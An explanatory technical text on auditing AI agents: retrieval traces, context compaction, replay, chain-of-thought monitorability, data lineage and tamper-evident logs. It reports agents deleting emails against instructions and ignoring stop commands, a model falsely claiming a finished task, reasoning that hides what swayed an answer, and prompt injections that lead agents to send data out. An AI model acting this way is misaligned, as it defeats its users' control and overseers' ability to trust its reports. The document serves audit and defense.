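*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, gives the example of an agent that answers managers' questions about leave. The agent uses retrieval, a search step that fetches passages from stored documents and adds them to the context. The search returns an outdated policy page, the agent's memory contains an exception once made for a different employee, and the employee in question works at a location with a stricter rule. Under *CAGE-1*, the agent should set the old page aside and pass the case to a person. Suppose it instead books six weeks of leave that the current policy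 forbids. The manager's prompt, "Can Jonas take six weeks from 1 June?", would be identical whichever page the agent had retrieved, so an auditor couldn't find the fault in it. A retrieval trace might look like this:

```
query    "extended leave, maximum length"
rank 1   leave-policy v3, superseded 2026-01-15    sent to model
rank 2   memory m-112, exception, other employee   sent to model
rank 3   leave-faq v9, current                     sent to model
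rank 4   leave-policy v4, current                  not sent
```

The harness passed only the top three results to the model, so the model never received the current policy, version 4. If version 4 had ranked second, the model would have had both versions and used the wrong one, which would need a different fix. A trace that contained only the name `leave-policy` would have hidden the problem.

Stale results like this are common when old and new versions sit in the same store. *StaleBench* (2026) tested agent memories that held several versions of one fact. The versions matched a question roughly equally well, and the search returned an outdated one 53% of the time. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a model with ordinary retrieval answered questions about software facts that had changed. It gave the superseded value in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on the type of fact. *Stale-Document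 Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents can make a model give wrong answers to questions it gets right without retrieval. It also notes that a document's date doesn't show whether it still applies, so the trace should record whether each version was in force at the time.

The trace establishes that the model had the old page, but not that the page caused the booking. As Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agent traces, a false memory entry can cause an action while supporting nothing. (Tracing that influence is a matter of data lineage.)

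### What a context snapshot contains

A context snapshot is a stored copy of everything the harness sent to the model for one call. The leave agent's snapshot would need these parts:

| Part | What to keep | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Full text and version | The operator may have rewritten them since |
| User messages | All of them, in order | A later message may withdraw an earlier one |
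| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions, argument formats | They determine which actions the model could request |
| Retrieved passages | Text, document version, rank, search query | To tell a retrieval fault from a model fault |
| Memory entries | Text, source, date written | To check whether the entry applied to this case |
| Model and settings | Exact version, reasoning effort, sampling settings | The same context can produce a different action under another version |

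OpenTelemetry's conventions leave most of this out by default, so a firm has to arrange in advance to record it. The log can hold a reference to text stored elsewhere, but Shah and Kathrotia note that if text from a session enters the agent's memory, the firm has to keep that session as long as the memory exists.

Memory entries need to record their source because agents tend to lose it. When a memory system merges entries, it may keep a claim but drop the limits on its use, so that "one manager allowed this once" becomes "this is allowed". Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

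The model's version is harder to determine. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report on an open-source recorder for agent runs, notes that providers may change a model's weights or routing without notice. A product name in the log may therefore refer to more than one model.

Even an exact copy of the request can be an incomplete record of what influenced the model's output. Inference servers cache intermediate results from text they have already processed to avoid repeating the work. If the harness rolls a run back and removes the abandoned steps from the context, the server may still hold the cached results for those steps. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the deleted text. The problem probably occurs mostly in sessions that stay open across a rollback.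 An auditor would need the server's cache identifier to rule it out, and commercial providers may not disclose it.

### Instructions lost in a summary

A snapshot of the first model call doesn't cover the later ones, because most harnesses, like Codex, condense a long context partway through a run. This step, called compaction, usually replaces the old text with a summary written by a model.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reported that the agent tried to delete emails anyway, ignored repeated commands to stop, and kept going until she shut it down on its host computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*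 quotes her explanation that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". She also said she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but might have missed one. A record of the agent's context before and after compaction could have shown which instructions it still had.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to review an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the context reached 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to go on. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped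 the instruction. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

In wider tests by the same group, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the summarizing models were small. The one proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of them, depending on the setting.

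*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports losses with larger models too, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules, one of which banned internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agents' scores mostly held up despite these losses, so good results don't show that the rules survived. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule may exist only in the discarded text.

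The loss of a policy from an agent's context may also be deliberate. *Governance Decay* (2026), which tested seven model families, describes agents that refuse a prohibited action while the policy is in their context but perform it after compaction. It also describes an attack in which someone who controls only a document the agent reads can make the summary more likely to leave out the policy.

The safest remedy is to keep important rules and permissions outside the context. If a policy decision point requires approval for every deletion, the rule applies whatever the summary contains. Some instructions exist only in a conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a separate program to extract these and attach them to each summary, which raised retention above 90%.

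For the audit, the harness should save the full context before each compaction, the summary that replaced it, and a list of the instructions kept or dropped. Salle and colleagues tried saving the old context to a file that the agent could reread. This made little difference to the two models with the largest context windows, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. An audit copy shouldn't affect the agent's performance, since it needn't know the copy exists.

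Shah and Kathrotia's 240 test runs suggest how much these records help to locate faults. With full records, their method found the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs. The figure was 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after each rewrite, 48.3% without the links from each piece of text to its source, and 10.8% with OpenTelemetry-style spans alone.

### Replaying a run

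Once a firm has stored all this, it may want to rerun the disputed case. It can replay an automated workflow without model calls exactly, provided the workflow's code hasn't changed and always takes the same next step given the same inputs. A workflow engine can save the result of every step in a history. To reconstruct a run, it executes the same code and supplies the saved results instead of contacting outside services.

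Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls rerunning a model call "a new experiment, not a reproduction." The output may differ because models usually pick each token partly at random, and the provider may have changed the model since the first run.

NovaFabric therefore distinguishes several modes of replay. In its mocked mode, the agent's code runs again but receives the stored answers from the model and the recorded tools. If the code makes a request that doesn't match the recording, the replay stops with an error instead of making a live call. For the leave booking, this would show that this version of the harness turns the recorded model output into this booking. This helps find faults in the harness, like the approvals that CrewAI saved but never carried out. But it can't show why the model asked for six weeks, and it is only as reliable as the stored outputs.

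A fresh run calls the model again, so it can only show what the agent tends to do. If an agent picks the wrong recipient in one run out of 20, there is about a 60% chance that it will pick the right one in all of ten fresh runs, and the firm might wrongly conclude that the original log was false.

Fresh runs are more useful for comparisons. If the leave agent books the forbidden six weeks in 60 of 100 runs with version 3 of the policy in its context, and in 2 of 100 with version 4, then version 3 makes the error more likely. The comparison doesn't prove that version 3 caused the disputed booking, and it applies to the original agent only if the same model is still available.

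### What written reasoning proves

Many models write out working steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. If the harness stored them, an auditor might find "The policy allows six weeks, so I'll book it" just before the booking. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that such text explains an answer only if the written steps affect the conclusion and disclose everything critical that led to it.

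*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways chain-of-thought monitoring can fail. The text may justify an answer that the model had already chosen. The model may need the extra tokens to compute the answer, although the words don't reflect the computation. Or the model's choice of words may encode information that a reader wouldn't notice.

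In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned hints that had changed their answers. They added the hints to test questions, for example that a professor had indicated answer D. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which reviews this work, the study used six types of hint, and models often disclosed them in well under 20% of the cases where they had used them. The researchers concluded that reading a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

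OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) announced a broader set of tests of whether a second model, the monitor, can work out a given fact about an agent's behaviour from its reasoning. The reasoning doesn't have to give a full account of what caused the behaviour. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication. The text is incomplete, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it.

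Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe three types of test:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change something in the input, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and the monitor has to detect whether this influenced the answer.
- **Process:** the model solves a problem that has only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning.
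- **Outcome:** the model's conduct has a property that can be checked independently, such as cheating on an impossible coding task, and the monitor has to detect it.

The score is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it does not flag. Random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may give the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer in 25% of runs without the hint and 85% with it. The smallest share of the matching answers that the hint must account for is:

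`(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71`

The monitor gets full credit for catching true cases if it flags at least 71% of them. Nobody can tell which individual answers the hint changed, and fresh runs of a disputed case have the same limit.

GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, did much better with the reasoning alone than with the actions and final answers alone, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues judged most of the models they tested to be fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitoring failures occurred in tasks with broken tools, where the model falsely claimed to have finished. A model can make that claim without working anything out, so its reasoning may contain no trace of the lie. The same may be true when an agent chooses an email's recipient from a short list.

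The newest results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning gives a monitor less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra writes less and more often leaves the reasoning empty or nearly so. In the medical test, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so the reasoning isn't always the part of the record that best shows what influenced a decision.

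OpenAI also tested how well models can control their reasoning when asked, such as by avoiding certain keywords. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it disguises its reasoning in ordinary work, and OpenAI found no sign that it can hide reasoning that a task requires. In a related sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that could read both the reasoning and the actions caught nearly every attempt.

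A stored chain of thought is evidence that the model produced those words at that point in the run. Its reliability as an account of why the agent acted is unknown, so investigators should use it as a lead. Guan and colleagues found that asking the model follow-up questions helps a monitor considerably, but the replies are new outputs written after the event.

Reasoning that mentions an influence is more useful evidence than reasoning that omits one. If the leave agent's reasoning quotes version 3 of the policy, the auditor can look for that version in the retrieval trace and rerun the agent with each version to compare the results. If the reasoning never mentions the policy page, the page may still have caused the agent's behavior. For the same reason, reasoning that doesn't mention a customer's gender can't support the claim that the agent ignored it. The auditor can check the March emails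 against P-7 without the reasoning, because that policy depends on grants and deliveries.

### Reasoning that the customer never receives

Auditors often can't read the original reasoning anyway. Guan and colleagues had to leave the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.x models out of their comparison because those models' APIs returned only summaries of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman write that developers withhold the raw text because competitors could train models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some developers have shared raw reasoning under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but a law firm investigating one email probably couldn't get the same access.

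A summary of the agent's reasoning may omit the one sentence that mentioned the stale page. Even raw reasoning can be hard to read. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI added "plain-language interpretations" to some excerpts in a report on a misbehaving agent. An auditor would want the original text alongside any interpretation.

Harnesses also delete reasoning. Anthropic's API, for example, has an option to clear earlier reasoning from the context to save space. When Salle and colleagues removed earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on a research benchmark fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's didn't fall. For some models, later steps depend partly on earlier reasoning, so the log should record when the harness removes it.

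A provider may delete stored reasoning after a set period, or keep none under a zero-retention agreement. A firm that gets a complaint months later would then have only what its own harness saved. The harness should therefore store whatever reasoning it receives during the run and mark whether it is the original or a summary.

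## Data lineage

A retrieval trace can show that the model had a client's file when it wrote an email, but not whether the email contains anything from that file. To determine that, an auditor needs a record linking each output to the data it was made from.

In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) define provenance as the record of where data came from and lineage as the record of how it changed afterwards. They consider it a mistake to treat the words as synonyms, but many people do. The W3C's PROV standard uses "provenance" for both, and Wang and colleagues call the graph of a whole agent run "execution provenance". An auditor usually needs both the origin and the changes, which data lineage in the broad sense covers.

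### The graph of one email

Suppose Alvarez asks the document agent to send outside counsel a summary of a client's record. The agent uses one tool to read the record, another to summarize it and a third to send the email. The lineage graph has nodes for the request, the tool calls and the data, and two types of edge:

```
r1 request         used as an argument (client)   t1 read_record
t1 read_record     produced                       d1 client record
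d1 client record   used as an argument (text)     t2 summarize
t2 summarize       produced                       d2 summary
d2 summary         used as an argument (body)     t3 send_email
r1 request         used as an argument (to)       t3 send_email
```

The auditor traces `send_email` backwards and finds that the recipient came from Alvarez and the body came from the client record, through the summary.

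Suppose the agent also read a public hearing notice before it wrote the summary. A list of tool calls would show `read_record`, `read_notice`, `summarize`, `send_email`. The list would be the same if the agent had summarized only the notice, in which case no client data would have left the firm. The graph shows which document ended up in the email. An auditor with the full text of every call could try to work this out by comparing documents, but that is slow for 400 emails and unreliable once the agent has reworded something. *GRADE* (2026) notes that in this type of lineage, steps that ran one after the other but exchanged nothing get no edge.

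The same structure helps a reviewer check an analysis. In an example from *LEDGER* (2026), an agent cleans hourly air-quality data and reports the typical daily pattern of pollution. The reviewer can trace a reported finding back through a plot and tables to the source data, and open the tool call behind each step.

Some edges are better evidence than others. Wang and colleagues distinguish edges that the running software recorded, edges that a person or model inferred afterwards, and edges that the agent declared about itself. The harness can record that `read_record` produced the client record, but a person or model has to infer whether that record changed the agent's choice of recipient. If the model names a source for its own output, that edge is only declared, and Wang and colleagues consider declared edges the weakest evidence of the three.

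### Copied text, changed decisions and stored memories

In the example, a separate tool wrote the summary. Often, though, the model writes the email itself with dozens of documents in its context, and no software records which ones it used. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool for inferring this from the logs of finished runs. It starts from an action, such as sending an email, and checks whether sources that outsiders could have written, such as web pages, influenced it.

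The easiest influence to detect is text that appears in the action, whether copied or reworded. NeuroTaint tries four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. When the agent reads a source, NeuroTaint adds a random identifier to the text. If the identifier turns up in the email, the agent copied it from there. This has to be set up before the run, and it fails if the agent drops the identifier.
2. It measures how much of the wording the source and the email share, and flags an overlap of 0.15 or more:

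   `overlap = longest common subsequence / length of the shorter text`

3. It converts both texts to embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. This can catch a paraphrase or a translation.
4. It splits long sources into pieces and compares each one, because a single relevant paragraph hardly affects the embedding of a whole web page.

*LMLineage* (2026) similarly uses embeddings to link each sentence of an agent's output to the best-matching passage in each input, and gives each link a confidence value. But *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) warns that such comparisons fail on short or restructured outputs, where similarity doesn't reflect how much information leaked. That is a serious weakness for payments, where the output may be just an amount and an account number.

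A source can also change a decision without any of its text appearing in the output. In one of Cai and colleagues' cases, an agent normally passes its search results to a tool that runs code. A poisoned search result contains a claim that a compliance rule requires sending everything to an outside address first, and the agent does so. The data it sends may include none of the instruction's text.

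To detect this, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test. It replaces the suspect source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a language model compare the two contexts and predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, the source is treated as having influenced the action. Rerunning the agent many times with and without the source, as one could with the two versions of the leave policy, would give more direct evidence but take more compute.

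Removing one source to test its influence can also miss that influence when another source contains the same information. If a client's address appears in both the record and an old email, the agent can still use it after either one is removed. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a removal test gave a higher rank to a value the model had used than to an unrelated passage. With one copy of the value in the prompt, the test was right 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. With two extra copies, it was right only 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

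Data can also influence an agent's actions days later through its memory. In another of Cai and colleagues' cases, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and puts the figure in a report on day 4. The log of the second session contains only a memory lookup and a report. NeuroTaint therefore labels each stored item with its original source and restores the label when the agent retrieves the item. The earlier checks then run on the later action. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, similarly keeps labels on files across commands and sessions.

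### How often NeuroTaint is right

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, a source influences the action. For comparison they ran FIDES, which enforces rules about data flows while an agent runs and mostly treats a path from a source to an action as a sign of influence. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences:

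| Evidence of the influence | Cases | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identifier copied | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Wording partly copied | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Passage from a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Text reworded or reused later | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Decision changed, no text carried over | 40 | 37 | 17 |

NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms in the 200 scenarios without influence, and FIDES raised 106. The comparison may be unfair to FIDES. It flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which suggests that something in the setup kept it from working there. Those four frameworks account for 40 of its 92 misses.

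TaintBench has 14 scenarios in which the output is about the same topic as the source but doesn't derive from it, and NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all of them. This would be a big problem for the law firm, because every document in a matter folder is about the same case.

False alarms would also make up more of the results in ordinary use, where influence of this type is presumably much rarer than in half of all runs. Suppose an outside source improperly influenced 100 of 10,000 emails. At TaintBench's error rates, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of them:

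`false alarms = 9,900 × 16/200 = 792`

Only about one flag in nine would be correct. The real share could be lower. Cai and colleagues write that "safe-control policies" used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If that term refers to the scenarios without influence, as the name suggests, the detector had an advantage there that it wouldn't have in practice.

The main test ran the agents on GPT-4.1 mini. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint detected only 54.7% of the intended influences. Cai and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the stronger model refusing suspicious actions, which sometimes left no influence to detect.

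### A source for every argument

An email can have a legitimate body and a malicious recipient, so a single source for the whole action isn't enough. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, record a source for each argument. Their software adds fields to every tool's description in which the model must state where each value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated it. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. For the email to counsel, the record might be:

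```
to     counsel@example.org     from r1 request         copied
body   "The client ..."        from d1 client record   derived
```

Agent-Sentry uses these records to block prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in content the agent reads. In one test case, some users ask the agent to email a contact called Lily. In other runs, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but a hidden instruction tells the agent to email her. A list of permitted recipients can't separate these cases because the address is the same in both. In the attack, however, the address came from retrieved content, and the user's request didn't mention an email.

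The system first applies a classifier to the pattern of calls and sources. If the result is unclear, it compares the values with those from earlier legitimate runs, and a language model decides the remaining cases. On Sequeira and Iqbal's own benchmark of 5,380 runs, the version with a trained classifier blocked 96.8% of attacks and let through 96.4% of legitimate runs.

The results on older benchmarks are weaker. The paper's abstract reports that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but those figures come from a rule-based version fitted and tested on the same runs. When Sequeira and Iqbal tested that version on runs not used to fit it, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. The trained classifier allowed only 69.1% of legitimate runs, and 36.4% for the shopping agent, which had just 11 legitimate training runs.

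It is also unclear how much of the performance depends on the graph. On the larger benchmark, the language model alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs, though it also received the source of each argument and had a carefully tuned prompt. With an untuned prompt, these figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0%.

Agent-Sentry's main weakness for an audit is that it relies on the model to report its own sources. It can catch some false reports, such as when the model attributes an address to the user but the address appears word for word in an email from a stranger. It has no equally direct check for a reworded paragraph. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their checks reduce this reliance but don't remove it.

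### Lineage recorded while the agent runs

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the runtime record the edges instead. Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and gives every result an identifier. When a later operation uses that result, Cordon adds an edge between the two. It also makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages in a queue until it has checked the whole task.

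In their main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key, summarizes them and prepares a message for the Slack chat channel of the staff on call. Each step is reasonable, but the graph connects the message to a secret:

`log with API key → summary → Slack message`

A filter that searches outgoing messages for the exact key could miss a reworded or encoded version, but Cordon can stop the message based on its origin.

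Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each included a harmful action. Without protection, all 45 actions went through. Safeguards modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45 in time. However, Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the risks that Cordon checks for, and not all of the workflows test lineage. For example, one group involves mass deletions, which Cordon blocks because of the number of files.

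The paper gives no separate false alarm rate. On ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on one, and 100% either way on the other), so it probably doesn't block much legitimate work. When Cordon requested approval and received it, average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait.

If a plugin changes data through a channel that Cordon can't observe, Cordon either blocks the plugin or records only that the action crossed its boundary. When the model writes a message with ten documents in its context, the runtime can identify which documents the model received but can't directly observe which ones the model used.

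### What ordinary data pipelines already have

Data engineers dealt with simpler versions of this problem long before language models. W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes entities (such as a file), activities (such as a conversion) and agents (whoever or whatever was responsible). Its relations include use, generation and derivation, so it can represent the graph of the email to counsel with few changes.

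OpenLineage is a standard format in which running jobs report the data they read and wrote. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows it at work in a small pipeline that loads a table of heart data, checks it, fills in missing values and checks it again. Each stage reports when it starts and finishes. Simplified, the events for the third stage might be:

```
START      job=impute   input=heart_raw
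COMPLETE   job=impute   input=heart_raw   output=heart_clean
```

A script can turn these events into a graph. The graph shows that the clean table came from the raw one through a step that fills in missing values, so later users can see that some values, six in this case, were never measured. The events can also record each table's columns and the number of missing entries.

An automated workflow can record data lineage with little extra work because its programmers already know what each step reads and writes. If a script that summarizes a firm's documents each evening logged its inputs and outputs as events, anyone could look up which documents went into Tuesday's summary, or find every summary that used a document with a mistake in it.

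Data lineage usually identifies only whole files or tables. If a script gives a model 40 documents to summarize and the summary contains a wrong filing deadline, the record lists all 40 documents but doesn't show which one the deadline came from. Lineage is harder to record for an agent because nobody knows its steps in advance.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends W3C PROV to agents. It adds their prompts, responses and decisions to the same graph as the rest of the workflow, partly through the Model Context Protocol. This helps trace a mistake when one agent's faulty output becomes another agent's input. Its open-source software records the graph in near real time, and its developers tested it on workflows that spanned small local devices, cloud services and supercomputers. However, a "used" edge between a model call and a document establishes only that the model received the document.

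### If everything in the context can influence the output

The main objection to lineage for agents is that a model processes its whole context at once, so any part of the context could affect any word of the output. A cautious system therefore has to label each output with all of its inputs. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), every item then ends up labelled "everything", and the labels are useless. A system that labels outputs with fewer inputs will miss some real influence.

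FIDES takes the cautious approach in its basic form. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper that introduced it, calls this "sound" but possibly "overly conservative". The paper also describes a way to narrow the labels, in which software estimates which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone so that it can't depend on the others. This has to happen before the agent acts, so it can't correct the lineage of an email already sent.

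Xu and colleagues' data suggest that marking everything is less wrong for a single model call than one might expect. They examined calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects, and only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. But errors add up over several steps. If each step has a 13% chance of dropping a piece of information, independently of the others, the chance that it survives five steps is:

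`0.87^5 ≈ 0.50`

About half of the labels on the final output would then be wrong.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how such labels spread among groups of agents. The simulation used abstract tasks with no language model, and assumed that an agent keeps every label it picks up. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools, but no layout could prevent the spread entirely.

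Sightline, Xu and colleagues' tool, tries to remove the wrong labels. It reads the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. A model can attend to text without using it, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate real use. It then sets a threshold that limits how often it drops a real influence. With examples from 999 project families and a limit of 1%, the calculation is:

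`k = 0.01 × (999 + 1) = 10`

Sightline takes one real influence from each family and uses the tenth-lowest of their scores as its threshold. If new calls resemble the examples, it will miss a real influence at most 1% of the time on average. In tests on four open models, it removed 44% to 66% of the wrong labels with this threshold, while the best competing method on each model removed 22% to 38%. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the wrong labels.

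The four models were small, and three language models supplied the labels treated as correct. Commercial providers don't disclose attention, so Xu and colleagues also had one model read another's recorded calls, which worked about as well. They tried this only with the same four models, and it may not work as well for a much larger model.

They also proved that weak attention doesn't rule out influence, because a model may barely attend to a text that decides its answer. This supports part of the objection. A 1% miss rate is fine for narrowing an investigation, but not for claiming that no March email contained anything from a particular client's record.

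The crude graph is better for showing that a client's record did not influence any emails. If the log of what entered each context is complete, and the graph has no path from the client's record to any email, then the record can't have influenced the emails through the agent. The crude graph marks too many connections, but that does no harm here because it shows none between the record and the emails. A firm that expects to make such claims should run each client's work in a separate context with separate memory, which removes most of the paths it would otherwise have to rule out.

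## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

A firm can claim that a client's record never influenced an email only if its log of what entered each context has no gaps. The claim that every March email had a grant also depends on a log without gaps. A log lacks integrity if someone changed or deleted entries after the harness wrote them, and it lacks completeness if the harness never wrote some entries at all. Cryptography is very good at exposing changes and deletions, but it does almost nothing about entries that were never written.

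### A hash chain with three entries

In a hash chain, the logging software stores each entry with a hash that it computes from that entry and the hash before it. Real logs use functions that nobody could work out by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. Suppose an agent pays three invoices, of 41, 72 and 63 euros, and the log holds only the amounts. The toy hash multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from 0:

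```
entry 1   41   (7 × 0  + 41) mod 97 = 41
entry 2   72   (7 × 41 + 72) mod 97 = 68
entry 3   63   (7 × 68 + 63) mod 97 = 54
```

To verify the log, an auditor repeats the calculation and compares the results with the stored hashes. If someone later changes the second payment to 27 to hide an overpayment, the hash should be (7 × 41 + 27) mod 97 = 23, but the log has 68. If the forger replaces the 68 with 23, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because (7 × 23 + 63) mod 97 is 30, not 54.

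A forger who can write to the whole log can replace that hash as well. The chain then reads 41, 23, 30 and is perfectly valid, so the auditor can detect the change only with a copy of the original final hash, 54. (With the toy hash, a forger could also change 72 to 169, which leaves the same remainder. Real hash functions make such substitutes infeasible to find.)

Now suppose the agent pays the 72 euros but the harness never writes the entry:

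```
entry 1   41   (7 × 0  + 41) mod 97 = 41
entry 2   63   (7 × 41 + 63) mod 97 = 59
```

This chain is valid too, and nobody has edited it. A saved copy of the final hash wouldn't help, because the final hash was 59 from the start.

### Signatures, checkpoints and timestamps

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. A signed log shows that the key holder vouched for those entries. But if the harness holds the key, whoever controls the harness can rewrite the log and sign it again.

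An outside checkpoint prevents this. The firm regularly sends the latest hash to another party, such as its auditor, and then can't change any earlier entry unnoticed. Entries written since the last checkpoint are still exposed. A checkpoint can also reveal that the newest entries have disappeared, if it was taken after they were written. The chain alone can't reveal this, which is why it still verified in Shaw's database crashes.

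A timestamping service signs a hash of the log together with the current time. The signature shows that the log existed in that form by then, so a firm can't write a log in July and claim it dates from March. It doesn't show that a payment took place at the time recorded in the log.

Many methods for protecting logs predate AI agents. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log for a machine that an attacker might take over, and an earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the details. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and deletes the old key. An attacker who takes over the machine finds only the current key and can't compute earlier ones, so they can't forge entries written before the takeover. A trusted machine that knows the first key can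 compute the later keys and check every entry.

Nothing protects the entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because it will then log "whatever the attacker wants it to write", as Schneier and Kelsey put it. When the harness itself is under suspicion, every entry has this problem, because the auditor could never trust the machine.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed that the logger is untrustworthy from the beginning. After each event, the logger must publish a signed commitment, a hash computed from the whole log up to that point. Outside auditors can then demand proof that an old event is still in the log and that each commitment extends the previous one.

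With an ordinary hash chain, proving that an entry belongs to the log can require every entry between it and the most recent one. Crosby and Wallach instead hash the entries in pairs, then hash the resulting hashes in pairs, and continue until one remains. The logger then proves that an entry belongs by supplying the neighbouring hash at each level, or about 27 hashes for 80 million events. Their prototype needed 3 KB for a proof that could take 800 MB with a chain.

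The auditors also have to compare the commitments they receive, because a dishonest logger could show each of them a different history. Even then, the method protects an event only after a client has inserted it correctly. In most agent systems that client is the harness, so any event the harness doesn't submit will be missing from the log.

### Why sealed records can't support a claim about every action

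Zhao and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any seal on the audited party's own records. They again assume that the audited party can leave actions out of its log but not invent them, and that independent writers are accurate.

By Corollary 1, no sound decision rule can return "supported" if one more violating email could always have gone out without changing any independent record the auditor reads. This is the case when the auditor has only the agent's log. The proof compares a history in which the claim is true with a second history that adds one email without a grant, which the agent leaves out of its log. The records are the same in both histories, but the claim is false in the second, so Lemma 1 applies.

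Corollary 3 extends the result to sealed logs. The agent's log contains the same entries in both histories, so its hashes and signatures are also the same and verify in both. An outside checkpoint doesn't help, because it covers only the entries that the agent submitted. Hashes, signatures and outside checkpoints therefore can't justify a finding of "supported". The worked case gives a possible example, since the signed log verified without the fourth email.

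Seals are still worth having. If the agent log has an outside checkpoint, the firm can't delete the entry for `press@example.net` after a complaint without detection. An independent record may still not be enough to support the claim, because the corollaries give only necessary conditions. If an email could bypass the gateway, the same doubt would remain.

### Records written by real harnesses

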